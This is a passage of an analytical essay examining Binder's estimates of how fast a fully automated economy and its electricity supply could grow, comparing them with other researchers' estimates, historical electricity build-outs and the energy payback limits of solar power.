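Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but the table shows that it would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46. The higher cost is also plausible. A $100,000 robot that works 5,000 hours a year at half a person's productivity costs $80,000 for each worker it replaces, compared with $7,500 for the robot in the main calculation.

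In an economy growing this fast, construction would rise from about 5% of output today to almost 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

The result is not specific to American industry. With free labour and today's operating hours, less detailed tables give maximum growth rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. The estimates for Ireland and the United Kingdom are higher, but their data have known problems. The comparison does not include China.

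### Depletion, delays and consumption

The next table adds one complication at a time, and each row keeps those above it.

| Added to the calculation | Plants run as today | Day and night, with stops | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mines and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
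| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

**Depletion.** Fast growth would force companies to use poorer ores and deeper wells, which take more equipment per tonne. Metals have little effect on the growth rate. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much capital, the 0.79 would fall only to 0.77. Oil is a bigger problem. The world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels and could recover roughly 1.5 trillion more, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building an economy five times the size of today's with current methods would take 2.5–3.5 trillion. Natural gas would last until the economy was about ten times today's size, and coal for much longer, though burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

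The table assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, counted from when materials are committed to when they become useful. These delays are shorter than construction times because builders commit materials gradually. In a factory that takes a year to build, the first steel goes in a year before the factory opens and the last machine goes in just before, so the average delay is about six months. If buildings took four years, with an average delay of two, construction delays alone would cut the 0.79 to 0.49.

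The delays exclude order backlogs. A large transformer takes about three months to make, but American buyers have been waiting more than two years for one. In an economy growing at its maximum rate, transformer factories would expand as fast as demand, so long backlogs would not build up. That assumption is reasonable for steady growth, but it does not show how to clear the existing backlogs.

**Consumption.** The last row uses a standard economic formula for dividing output between consumption and growth. The chosen growth rate is (*r* − *ρ*)/*θ*, where *r* is the fastest rate possible, *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Setting *θ* to 1.5 and *ρ* to 0.10 reproduces the figures in the table. A growth rate of 0.32 a year is a little over half the fastest possible rate and doubles the economy in 2.2 years.

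Actual saving could be much higher or lower. Rival countries would have a reason to consume less. If two economies of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which growth under automation depends almost entirely on how saving responds.

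Several of these problems could occur together. If labour costs ten times as much as in the main case and plants keep today's hours, the result is 0.33. Depletion and delays reduce this to about 0.27 if they take the same proportion as in the first column of the table, and the consumption formula lowers it to 0.11. This rough calculation gives a doubling time of a little over six years. Growth at that rate would still be three times as fast as the IEA's forecast for growth in electricity demand in 2026.

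### Replacing fossil fuels

Power plants that burn no fuel need more capital per unit of electricity, which slows the whole economy's growth, as in the small example. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an electricity industry rebuilt around one technology at a time, with electricity replacing the fuel that other industries burn. Total electricity use rises by only 42%, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines.

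| Source of electricity | Growth rate at 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs | At projected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without batteries | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The comparable rate with today's energy mix is 0.79. At 2030 costs, the economy would double in about 18 months with solar and batteries, or 17 months with nuclear.

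Both would probably be slower in practice. Four-hour batteries would not last a winter night, so an all-solar grid would need more storage or a backup. The nuclear figure leaves out the extra delay from construction, which takes at least five years in most countries. Consumption would slow growth too. With the same formula as before, the solar economy would double in three years even without any delays. (The energy needed to build the plants sets a separate limit.)

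### Cheaper equipment and older methods

Binder thinks estimates based on 2017 production methods understate how fast an automated economy could grow, because companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and growth was slow. For example, companies have less reason to buy durable equipment when they could double their money within a year by investing it elsewhere.

Suppose a solid workshop costs $100,000 and loses 3% of its value a year, while a flimsy one costs $60,000 and loses 10%. At an interest rate of 5%, the yearly cost of wear and tied-up money is $8,000 for the solid workshop and $9,000 for the flimsy one. If the money could instead grow at 70% a year, the costs would be $73,000 and $48,000, so the flimsy one would be much cheaper.

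Binder starts from a rate of 0.68, which includes construction delays but assumes that AI shortens them. Redesigning equipment to be cheaper and shorter-lived raises the rate to a little under 0.85 in his most ambitious case. That case depends on how far engineers could cut back each kind of building or machine, and the limits he uses are guesses by Anthropic's model Claude that aren't based on measurements.

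He is more confident about removing things that only people need, such as offices and drivers' cabs, which raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Combining both changes with better management and more labour-intensive methods raises it to 1.28–1.41.

Old production methods could also speed up growth. American industry's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because companies have replaced workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill needs more workers but less equipment per tonne of steel, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap. When the model can use methods from any of five different years, and most of the other changes are included, the growth rate is 1.7–1.8 a year.

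Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1–2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. The estimate does not subtract consumption, and he has not recalculated the effects of depletion. The faster rates also depend more on cheap robots, since the older methods use more labour.

### A simpler estimate from the value of factories

Davidson and Hadshar use much less data to reach their estimate of about a year. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year by making equipment, it can produce the equivalent of itself in one year. *The industrial explosion* lists $5.4 billion of physical capital and $2.6 billion of value added (sales minus purchased inputs) for all American manufacturing in 2022.

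Both figures must be in trillions. In Binder's tables, all private equipment and buildings used by American industry are worth about $27 trillion, so manufacturing's $5.4 trillion would be a fifth of the total. The unit error doesn't affect the ratio, since dividing $5.4 trillion of capital by $2.6 trillion of annual value added still gives about two years. Davidson and Hadshar also print the formula inverted, as value added divided by capital, but their result correctly divides capital by value added.

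This method omits two effects that almost cancel out. If new equipment immediately helps to make more equipment, the doubling time falls from 2.1 years to 1.4. Replacing a tenth of the capital each year (an assumed rate) raises it to 1.8.

Davidson and Hadshar cut the doubling time from two years to one mainly by assuming that AI would run factories much better, which they think could shorten it by a factor of two to four. They expect night work to make up for the cost of replacing human labour. Their calculation, unlike Binder's, leaves out the capital of the industries that supply manufacturers, including power companies, which need far more capital per dollar of output than most factories.

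Their second approach starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories in that time would be very expensive, so they lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, then shorten it again because AI would cut design and management costs. They trust this approach less. Elsewhere in the note they expect robots to take "a few years" to double at first, and point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

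Binder's agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the capital-based method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his own work.

### Can 2017 averages describe such a different economy?

Binder assumes that each dollar of machinery would need the same inputs as in 2017, even though machinery's share of output would grow sixteenfold in the fast-growing economy he describes. New factories might need more inputs if they had to use worse sites and less suitable materials, or fewer if they were better than average because they were newer.

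Dollar totals can also hide a shortage of a particular part. An excavator and a machine that prints circuits on chips may both count as machinery, but money spent on more excavators produces no chips. Turbine blades are a tiny share of the economy, but a gas plant can't generate power without them. In Binder's calculation, blade foundries grow at the same rate as everything else. If they could double only every three years, the rest of the economy would have to slow down or find a substitute, such as solar panels.

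Some of the errors make his estimate too low. Official figures for wear include equipment that owners scrap because something better is available, which would not happen if technology stood still. Using more detailed tables also raised the American result from 0.54 to 0.61. The averages are good enough to suggest that this kind of economy would double in about a year or two, but they can't show whether the first few doublings would run into a shortage of some specialised part.

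### Economists' doubts

Economic theory does not rule out very fast growth. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, even without automated research. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth. But they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that US economic growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

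Moll and Imas accept that AI itself will improve quickly, but they argue that double-digit growth needs several conditions to hold at once, including automation across the whole economy, customers for the extra output, and companies willing to invest in producing it. AI companies already want much more electricity, so customers are easier to find for electricity than for most goods.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of tasks that all depend on one another. Machines improve quickly and people slowly, so the tasks that people still do become "weak links" that limit total output. In the main simulation, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without any acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Jones and Tonetti call these numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken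 over in the past. They base future automation on this history, so the result is a forecast of gradual automation and does not test what would happen if robots could soon do everything.

The size of the effect depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is below 1 when tasks are poor substitutes. If tasks that account for a share *s* of costs became free and unlimited and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(−*σ*/(1 − *σ*)). Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. With *s* at 0.5, the formula gives the same result if *σ* is 0.2, but output would double if *σ* were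 0.5.

The formula holds the other half of the inputs fixed, but many office workers would move to the jobs that AI could not do. Binder's argument that production could grow 20-fold while people still did one task in 20 assumes that everyone could move to that task. If only electricians could do it, growth would stop much sooner. Growing 20-fold would take about five years at 0.59 a year, or a little over nine at 0.32. For electricity, it would mean an increase from an average of about 3,300 GW to 65,000 GW.

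Binder's argument also requires fewer tasks to be automated than a forecast of GDP growth does, because the economy he describes depends on mining, manufacturing, construction and utilities. A shortage of nurses or teachers would limit GDP growth without preventing robots from building power plants, so electricity supply could grow fast even if GDP grew slowly.

The best survey of expert opinion is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It covered 401 members of the public and 159 specialists between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name. The specialists were 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with excellent track records. The median forecast in each group was growth of 2.5% a year. For a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI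 beats people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected about 4%, which would double the economy in 18 years.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly it would arrive. This counts somewhat against Binder's view that economists predict slow growth only because they do not expect full automation. But the scenario in the study fell short of full automation, since machines that are better at many tasks may still leave many others that limit growth.

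Fast growth also might not last long. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. Binder's own figures support this for oil, which would run out before the economy had grown fivefold. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, the economy would reach 30 times its present size in under six years, so it would soon have to change its methods and materials.

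### Possible or likely

A reader who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair description, because the growth rate follows from the assumption that robots can do all the work, and an input-output table doesn't show when they will be able to.

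Turning the result into a forecast requires that date, and Cotra's and Lee's estimates for the more demanding goal of self-sufficient AI are decades apart. The forecast also has to include the years needed to shift today's economy, which makes relatively few machines, towards one that makes mostly machines, metals and buildings.

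## How long the first doubling of electricity would take

Even if robots could do all the work tomorrow, the American economy could not start doubling every year, because it makes too little of what such growth requires. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and primary metals such as steel and aluminium from 0.6% to almost 7%, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The electricity industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each extra unit it produces, so it would be among the last to double.

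Binder estimates that electricity generation would double about four years after full automation and double again two years later. The four-year estimate depends on an investment boom, factories that run almost continuously, and power plants that take about a year to build.

### A formula for the start

Binder begins with a simple model in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Investors build a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a steady flow of goods from the rest of the economy. *K* is the sector's capital and *g* is its growth rate. *Y* is the yearly output of the existing economy, which stays constant, and *s* is the share of it that goes into the automated sector. The capital then grows at this rate:

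d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1). Each dollar of yearly output requires *k* dollars of capital, so the sector produces *K*/*k* a year. Total output has doubled when *K*/*k* equals *Y*. Putting *K* = *kY* into the solution gives the time to double:

*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

The United States invests about 13% of its GDP in buildings and equipment, including housing, and Binder treats this as a rough upper limit for *s*. Using round figures for illustration, a growth rate of 0.6 a year and $3 of capital per dollar of output give a *gk*/*s* of 13.8 and a doubling time for output of 4.5 years, compared with Binder's answer of about five years.

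Most of the growth comes late. If the existing economy produces 100 units a year, the automated sector's output is 17 units a year after two years, 37 after three, and 100 after four and a half.

The next table shows the doubling time in years for different values of *s* and *g*, with *k* still at 3.

| Share of output invested | *g* = 0.3 | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
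| 5% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

Cutting investment by a factor of 130 makes the wait only 2.4–3.3 times as long. Halving a sector's funding sets it back by at most one doubling, or 1.2 years when *g* is 0.6. An investment of 0.1% of American GDP is roughly $30 billion a year, less than the price of one 1 GW AI data centre. A few rich companies could therefore start the process without much outside support, though they would have to wait over a decade for the result.

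The formula treats all output as one good, so it cannot show whether electricity would double sooner or later than everything else.

### Seventy-one industries

Binder's main calculation uses the 2017 input-output tables for the United States, simplified to 71 industries because solving it with the full tables would take too long. A computer searches for the best plan for an imaginary central planner, who decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much new capital it gets.

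No industry can produce more than its capital allows. New capital can come only from the output left after industries have supplied one another, replaced worn-out equipment and provided people with everything they consume today. Foreign trade stays at its present level, so the planner cannot import extra machinery.

The planner also needs a goal, but the choice makes little difference over a long enough period. Whether the planner ultimately wants more electricity or more shoes, the best plan is to move to the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip similarly takes a detour to reach a fast road and leaves it near the destination.

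*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these times for the output of utilities:

| Utilities output | Today's hours, free labour (years) | Today's hours, with the cost of robots and computing (years) | Near-continuous running, with the same costs (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

At today's operating hours, the first doubling of electricity takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. By then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix, in which it would double every 1.3 years. The cost of robots and computing adds only a few months to the first doubling, while longer operating hours save almost two years.

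American tables count gas and water supply as utilities along with electricity, so these figures only approximate those for electricity alone. Binder uses them as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry needs energy.

The near-continuous case probably assumes too much extra output from existing power plants. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that utilities run at 73% of capacity today. Raising that to 100% would increase output by 37% without any new plants, more than a third of the way to a doubling. Electricity companies cannot easily do this, because demand rises and falls during the day and solar farms produce nothing at night. Norris and colleagues found room on the grid for 126 GW of new demand from users who accept cuts at peak times, but even that is only about 26% of average American consumption.

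### Machinery first, electricity last

In Binder's results, machinery and metals double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities take longest. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose an economy produces $100 a year and invests $13 a year. Machinery makers produce $1 of the output with $1 of capital, while power companies produce $2 with $10 of capital. Doubling machinery output therefore takes $1 of new capital, or four weeks of the economy's total investment, while doubling electricity output takes $10, or nine months of it.

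The planner also has a reason to build machinery factories before power plants. A new machine tool can make parts for power plants or for more machine tools, so building one early increases how many of both can be built later.

American industry expanded in the same order during the Second World War. Machine tool makers raised their yearly output from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling it roughly every 13 months. Electricity generation grew by only 55% between 1940 and 1944.

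The number of robots would also start near zero. With near-continuous running, Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder considers the early growth comparable to Epoch AI's estimates of how fast factories could make humanoids. That growth is near the top of the range that Denain and Rivière found plausible, so robot production could start more slowly, which would delay the power plants as well.

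Tearing down old buildings and machines for their parts would not help much. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, many of them in industries that would matter less in a fast-growing economy. Binder let the planner scrap this capital and reuse some of its value, and the first doubling came at most a few months sooner, even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large share. Most of these assets are still in use, and assets such as houses can't be converted into transformer factories. Postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars and furniture made almost no difference, because they are less than 2% of consumption.

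### Building delays and saving

The times so far assume that a power plant starts working as soon as its builders have the materials. Binder adds a delay during which new capital uses up resources but produces nothing, and assumes that nothing is under construction at the start.

The basic calculation also assumes that people consume no more than they do today while the economy grows, so investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder says that no real economy would hold consumption down for that long, so he limits the share of output that goes into investment. In the early years, the share can be below this limit because consumption never falls below today's level.

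The table shows the years until utilities output doubles. All the figures assume near-continuous running.

| Limit on the share of output invested | No delay | Average delay of 6 months | Average delay of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. With a limit of 50% and a six-month delay, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. With 30% and a one-year delay, quadrupling takes more than ten years in total.

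A six-month delay adds 1.7 years to the first doubling in the top row because it recurs at several steps that must happen in order. Builders first equip factories that make machines. Those machines equip the factories that make generators and transformers, which crews then install in a power plant.

An average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction, which is fairly close to how long a solar farm takes to build. A nuclear reactor that takes five years to build has an average delay of about two and a half years, far outside the range the table covers.

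Investing less than 50% of output slows growth considerably, but investing more than about 70% brings no further gain because the industries that make machinery and buildings cannot expand any faster. All American private investment, including software and other intangible assets, is about 18% of GDP, so even the 30% row assumes a large increase. At 20%, the first doubling takes just under six years with no delay. If a six-month delay adds another year and a half, as it does in the 30% row, the total is more than seven years.

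A country could invest a much larger share of its output than the United States does now. China has invested over 40% for most of the past two decades. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that an arms race could push the share very high, while attractive new consumer goods or fear of a catastrophe could lower it.

The four-to-five-year range also depends on factories running day and night. At today's operating hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years before any delay. A six-month delay adds the same 1.7 years, bringing the total to about six years.

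### Assumptions that make the estimate too fast

The first doubling is timed from the day robots and AI can do every job at a reasonable cost. Binder assumes that engineers have already finished the research needed to create them, and that the AI needs about as much computing as a human brain. Any earlier years in which robots can do most jobs but not all are not counted.

Real investors would also be slower than a planner who knows the best plan from the start. They would disagree about which factories to build, and some would wait to see whether demand lasted, as turbine makers have done. Binder expects them to bid against other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Higher prices would encourage underused factories to produce more and might draw more people into factory work for a while. AI companies are already having a similar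 effect on a small scale by outbidding utilities for transformers.

The calculation includes no time for permits or grid connections. The median American power plant completed in 2023 had waited 55 months (about 4.6 years) for its connection, longer than the calculation's entire 4.3 years. Binder argues that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of the date, but the same few years could make the time between full automation and the first doubling of electricity twice as long.

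Because the calculation covers only 71 industries, it can miss shortages of specialised products such as turbine blades even more easily than the full tables can. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* similarly objected that advanced chips, which need a very complex supply chain, might hold back growth after a few doublings, if not at the first. Binder replied that he doubted it but had not looked in detail, and that the problem could be hidden within a larger industry.

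Finally, Binder assumes that power companies keep using today's mix of fuels. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the economy's maximum growth rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48 a year if industry runs on electricity from present-day solar farms. These rates leave out construction delays and assume that companies have stopped paying for things only human workers need. In the simple formula, with 13% of output invested and *k* still at 3, switching to solar lengthens the first doubling from 2.9 to 5.2 years.

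### Assumptions that make it too slow

Binder's planner has to use the production methods of 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 1–2 a year for methods better suited to cheap robot labour. At that rate, the first doubling would take 1.9–3.2 years by the simple formula. Binder has not repeated the 71-industry calculation with those methods.

The transition would also be shorter if, as Binder expects, the economy is already making more machinery and using more automation when full automation arrives. The expansion of turbine, transformer and battery factories for today's AI boom is a small step in that direction, and AI-directed human workers could expand production much further. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate in *The industrial explosion* looks too high, but even a doubling of machinery output would reduce the initial shortage.

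A single country could also import machines to get started, although the world as a whole could not. China would have less need for imports because it already makes more than half of the world's steel and far more machinery than the United States. In a comment on his series, Binder says he could not find reliable Chinese data but expects growth would be somewhat faster there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

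Doubling electricity in four to five years looks optimistic for a country that starts with today's American factories, queues and permit rules. The waits for turbines and grid connections are well documented, but the gains from better production methods are estimates for an economy that does not exist yet. Four to five years would be more realistic if the country had already invested heavily in factories and power equipment for several years and approvals no longer delayed projects.

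### How fast countries have doubled their electricity

A first doubling in four or five years would be very fast, but several countries have come close to that pace or exceeded it.

| Country and period | Electricity generated at the start (TWh a year) | At the end (TWh a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1928–1937 | 5.0 | 36 | 3.2 |
| South Korea, 1961–1970 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
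| China, 2002–2007 | 1,654 | 3,282 | 5.1 |
| Japan, 1960–1970 | 115 | 360 | 6.1 |
| United States, 1940–1944 | 180 | 280 | 6.3 |
| United States, 1950–1960 | 334 | 759 | 8.4 |

The two fastest countries started with very little electricity. In 1928 the Soviet Union generated as much as a 1 GW data centre would use in seven months. Both countries could also buy turbines and generators from more industrialised ones, which Binder's planner cannot do.

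China is a better comparison because it was already one of the world's largest electricity producers and built most of its own equipment. In 2006 it added about 100 GW of power plants, most of them coal-fired. It did this with human workers, so a country with enough labour, factories and political support can double its electricity supply in five years without robots.

The United States during World War II is the closest match to the near-continuous case. Generating capacity grew by less than a quarter between 1940 and 1944, so running existing plants for more hours supplied much of the extra electricity. Even with the government directing industry and rationing consumer goods, electricity output grew more slowly than Binder expects it to after full automation.

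A doubling would now require adding much more electricity. To double its 4,200 TWh in 4.3 years, the United States would have to add an average of almost 1,000 TWh a year, about twelve times its increase in 2025 and twice China's. The second doubling would add 8,400 TWh in a little over two years. No country in the table grew at that rate, even from a tiny base.

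## The limit set by the energy needed to build power plants

Building power plants takes energy to crush ore, melt steel, silicon and glass, and transport the parts. When electricity supply doubles every ten years, this construction accounts for a small part of total energy use. If supply doubled every year, building new plants could take most of the electricity that existing ones generate.

With today's solar panels, an all-solar economy probably could not double its electricity supply in much less than a year, even with unlimited robot labour. Binder has sketched a far lighter solar system that could in theory double in about two weeks, but it relies on technology that nobody makes at scale.

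### Energy payback time

A power system's energy payback time, *T*, is how long it must run to generate as much energy as was used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and generates 10 MJ a day has a *T* of ten days. One MJ is 0.28 kilowatt-hours.

Suppose a country's power plants generate *P* units of energy a year, and raising yearly output by one unit takes *T* units of energy. If the country uses all the energy it generates to build more plants, its output rises by *P*/*T* units a year. The growth rate is therefore 1/*T*, and the shortest doubling time is 0.693 × *T* years. If *T*, the energy payback time, is one year, output doubles in about eight months at the fastest.

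Growing at that rate would leave no electricity for anything else, including AI. If the country uses only a share *f* of its electricity to build new plants, the growth rate is *f*/*T*. The table shows how large *f* has to be.

| Energy payback time | To double every 5 years | To double every 2 years | To double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6% | 14% | 29% |
| 1 year | 14% | 35% | 69% |
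| 1.6 years | 22% | 55% | 111% |

A share above 100% means that the system cannot grow that fast on its own energy. In *Energy payback for energy systems ensembles during growth*, Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010) pointed out that a fleet of power plants can consume more energy than it supplies if it grows too fast, even when each plant performs well.

While a technology is small, it can grow faster than this limit allows by using energy from other sources. World solar capacity doubled every 2.5 years up to early 2026. With an energy payback time of one year, making the new panels took the equivalent of about 28% of all solar output. This caused no shortage because solar supplies less than a tenth of the world's electricity, and Chinese panel factories get much of their electricity from coal. The share falls with slower growth. *Materials, energy, water, and emissions nexus impacts*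 estimates that producing the materials for solar power would take 6–12% of solar generation in 2050 in one of the IEA's climate scenarios.

### Electricity becomes the slowest industry

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a payback time for every American industry. The payback time for steel, for example, is the time steel mills take to produce all the steel needed to replace them, including the steel their suppliers use. The calculation assumes that robots do all the work and factories run almost continuously.

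| Industry | Payback time with today's energy sources | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30 days | 19 months |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Electricity has a short payback time today partly because industry gets much of its energy by burning fuel directly, which the electricity figure excludes. In the solar column, electricity replaces that fuel, and power companies build solar panels instead of gas or coal plants. The payback time rises to almost 1.6 years, far longer than for any other industry.

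A payback time of 1.6 years limits growth to a rate of 0.64 a year, or one doubling every 13 months. The economy as a whole would take at least 17 months to double, compared with seven months using today's energy sources. An economy running on today's solar panels therefore could not reach Binder's central estimate for a fully automated economy, a growth rate of 1–2 a year.

### Checking the figure against life-cycle studies

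Life-cycle studies add up the energy used at each stage of manufacturing. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) gives an energy payback time of 1.0 year for ordinary silicon panels on a European roof and 0.8 years for cadmium telluride panels, which use a thin film instead of silicon wafers. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) also gives about a year for solar systems in general.

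How quickly a solar panel generates as much energy as was used to make it depends heavily on sunlight. According to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021), the same Chinese-made panel would take 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada.

Binder's 1.6 years is longer than most of these figures, partly because life-cycle studies usually credit solar electricity with the fuel that a conventional power plant would have burned to generate it. Suppose making a solar power system takes 3,000 kilowatt-hours of fuel, and the system generates 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. If a conventional plant would burn 3,000 kilowatt-hours of fuel to generate the same amount, the payback time by this method is one year.

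In an all-solar economy, the payback time depends on how manufacturers used the fuel. If they burned it in a power plant to get 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, the payback time is still one year. If they burned it in furnaces, and electric furnaces would need just as much energy, the payback time is three years. Solar manufacturing uses both electricity and heat, so 1.6 years is plausible.

Silicon accounts for only part of the energy. Purifying the silicon and turning it into finished panels takes roughly 300 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of panels, based on the figures Stucki and colleagues list. The panels generate that much in under four months on a European roof. Most of the remaining energy goes into materials such as glass, aluminium and steel, and into the electrical equipment.

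Solar manufacturing is still improving. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) uses data from 83 factories and estimates emissions at 19.7 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, down from 35.8 in the 2024 study. The energy payback time has probably fallen too, although the two calculations assume different systems and use different background data, and lower emissions don't always mean lower energy use.

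Batteries lengthen the time a power plant takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. Ember's design for a 1 GW data centre in Las Vegas has 17 GWh of storage. If each kilowatt-hour of storage takes 200 kilowatt-hours of energy to make (an assumed figure), making the batteries takes 3.4 TWh, as much as the data centre uses in almost five months.

### How much energy materials need

Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and any process that separates the two needs a minimum amount of energy. Chemists calculate this minimum from the Gibbs free energy, which measures how much useful work a chemical change needs or releases. The table gives Binder's figures for some materials in a solar power system.

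| Material | Minimum energy (MJ per kg) | Energy used today (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 6.6 | 13 |
| Aluminium | 29 | 76 |
| Polyethylene | 17.5 | 28 |
| Silicon for electronics | 8 | 66 |
| Copper | below 0 | 37 |

The minimum energy needed to produce copper from ore is below zero because most copper ore contains sulphur, which releases more energy when it reacts with oxygen than is needed to separate the metal. Real copper production still uses a lot of energy because miners have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

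Binder estimates that the world's best iron and aluminium plants use at most about twice the minimum energy. Industry averages are worse, especially for aluminium. *Calculating the chemical exergy of materials* puts the iron and steel industry at about 50% of ideal efficiency, or twice the minimum energy, and cites other estimates of 33% and 45%. For aluminium it cites 16–40%, or 2.5 to 6 times the minimum. *The Materials Science behind Sustainable Metals and Alloys* finds that most other metals are produced at below 10% efficiency, but they matter less because the world makes far more iron and aluminium.

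Studies suggest that industry could roughly halve its energy use. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* (2017) estimated that the best available equipment would have saved 26% of the energy used in American aluminium production for structural uses in 2010, and that technologies still in development would have saved another 23%. MIT News reported in 2013 that, for the five materials whose production uses the most energy, even the most aggressive scenario researchers considered cut energy use by only about 50%.

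AI might find manufacturing processes that use less energy, but it cannot lower the minimum energy that chemistry requires to make each material. Halving the energy used per kilogram would at best cut an energy payback time of one year to six months. To reach a payback time of days, engineers would have to build plants with far less material.

### A solar system that lasts one year

Today's solar panels are heavy because they have to survive decades of wind, hail and moisture. Glass and an aluminium frame make up most of their weight. If electricity supply doubled every few weeks, a panel that lasted a year would be durable enough, because its electricity could help build many replacements in that time.

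Binder used Anthropic's model Claude to help design a solar power system that lasts one year and takes as little energy as possible to build. The panel is a plastic film that machines unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel.

The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, whereas the silicon wafers in the 2024 life-cycle study are 160 micrometres thick. One layer captures visible light and the other infrared. A coating of aluminium oxide about one micrometre thick on each face keeps out moisture, which damages perovskite.

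Nobody makes this kind of panel at scale. Binder assumes the panel converts 25% of sunlight into electricity, slightly below the laboratory record of 28% for small cells of the same type. The cells would also have to keep working outdoors for a year inside a very thin film.

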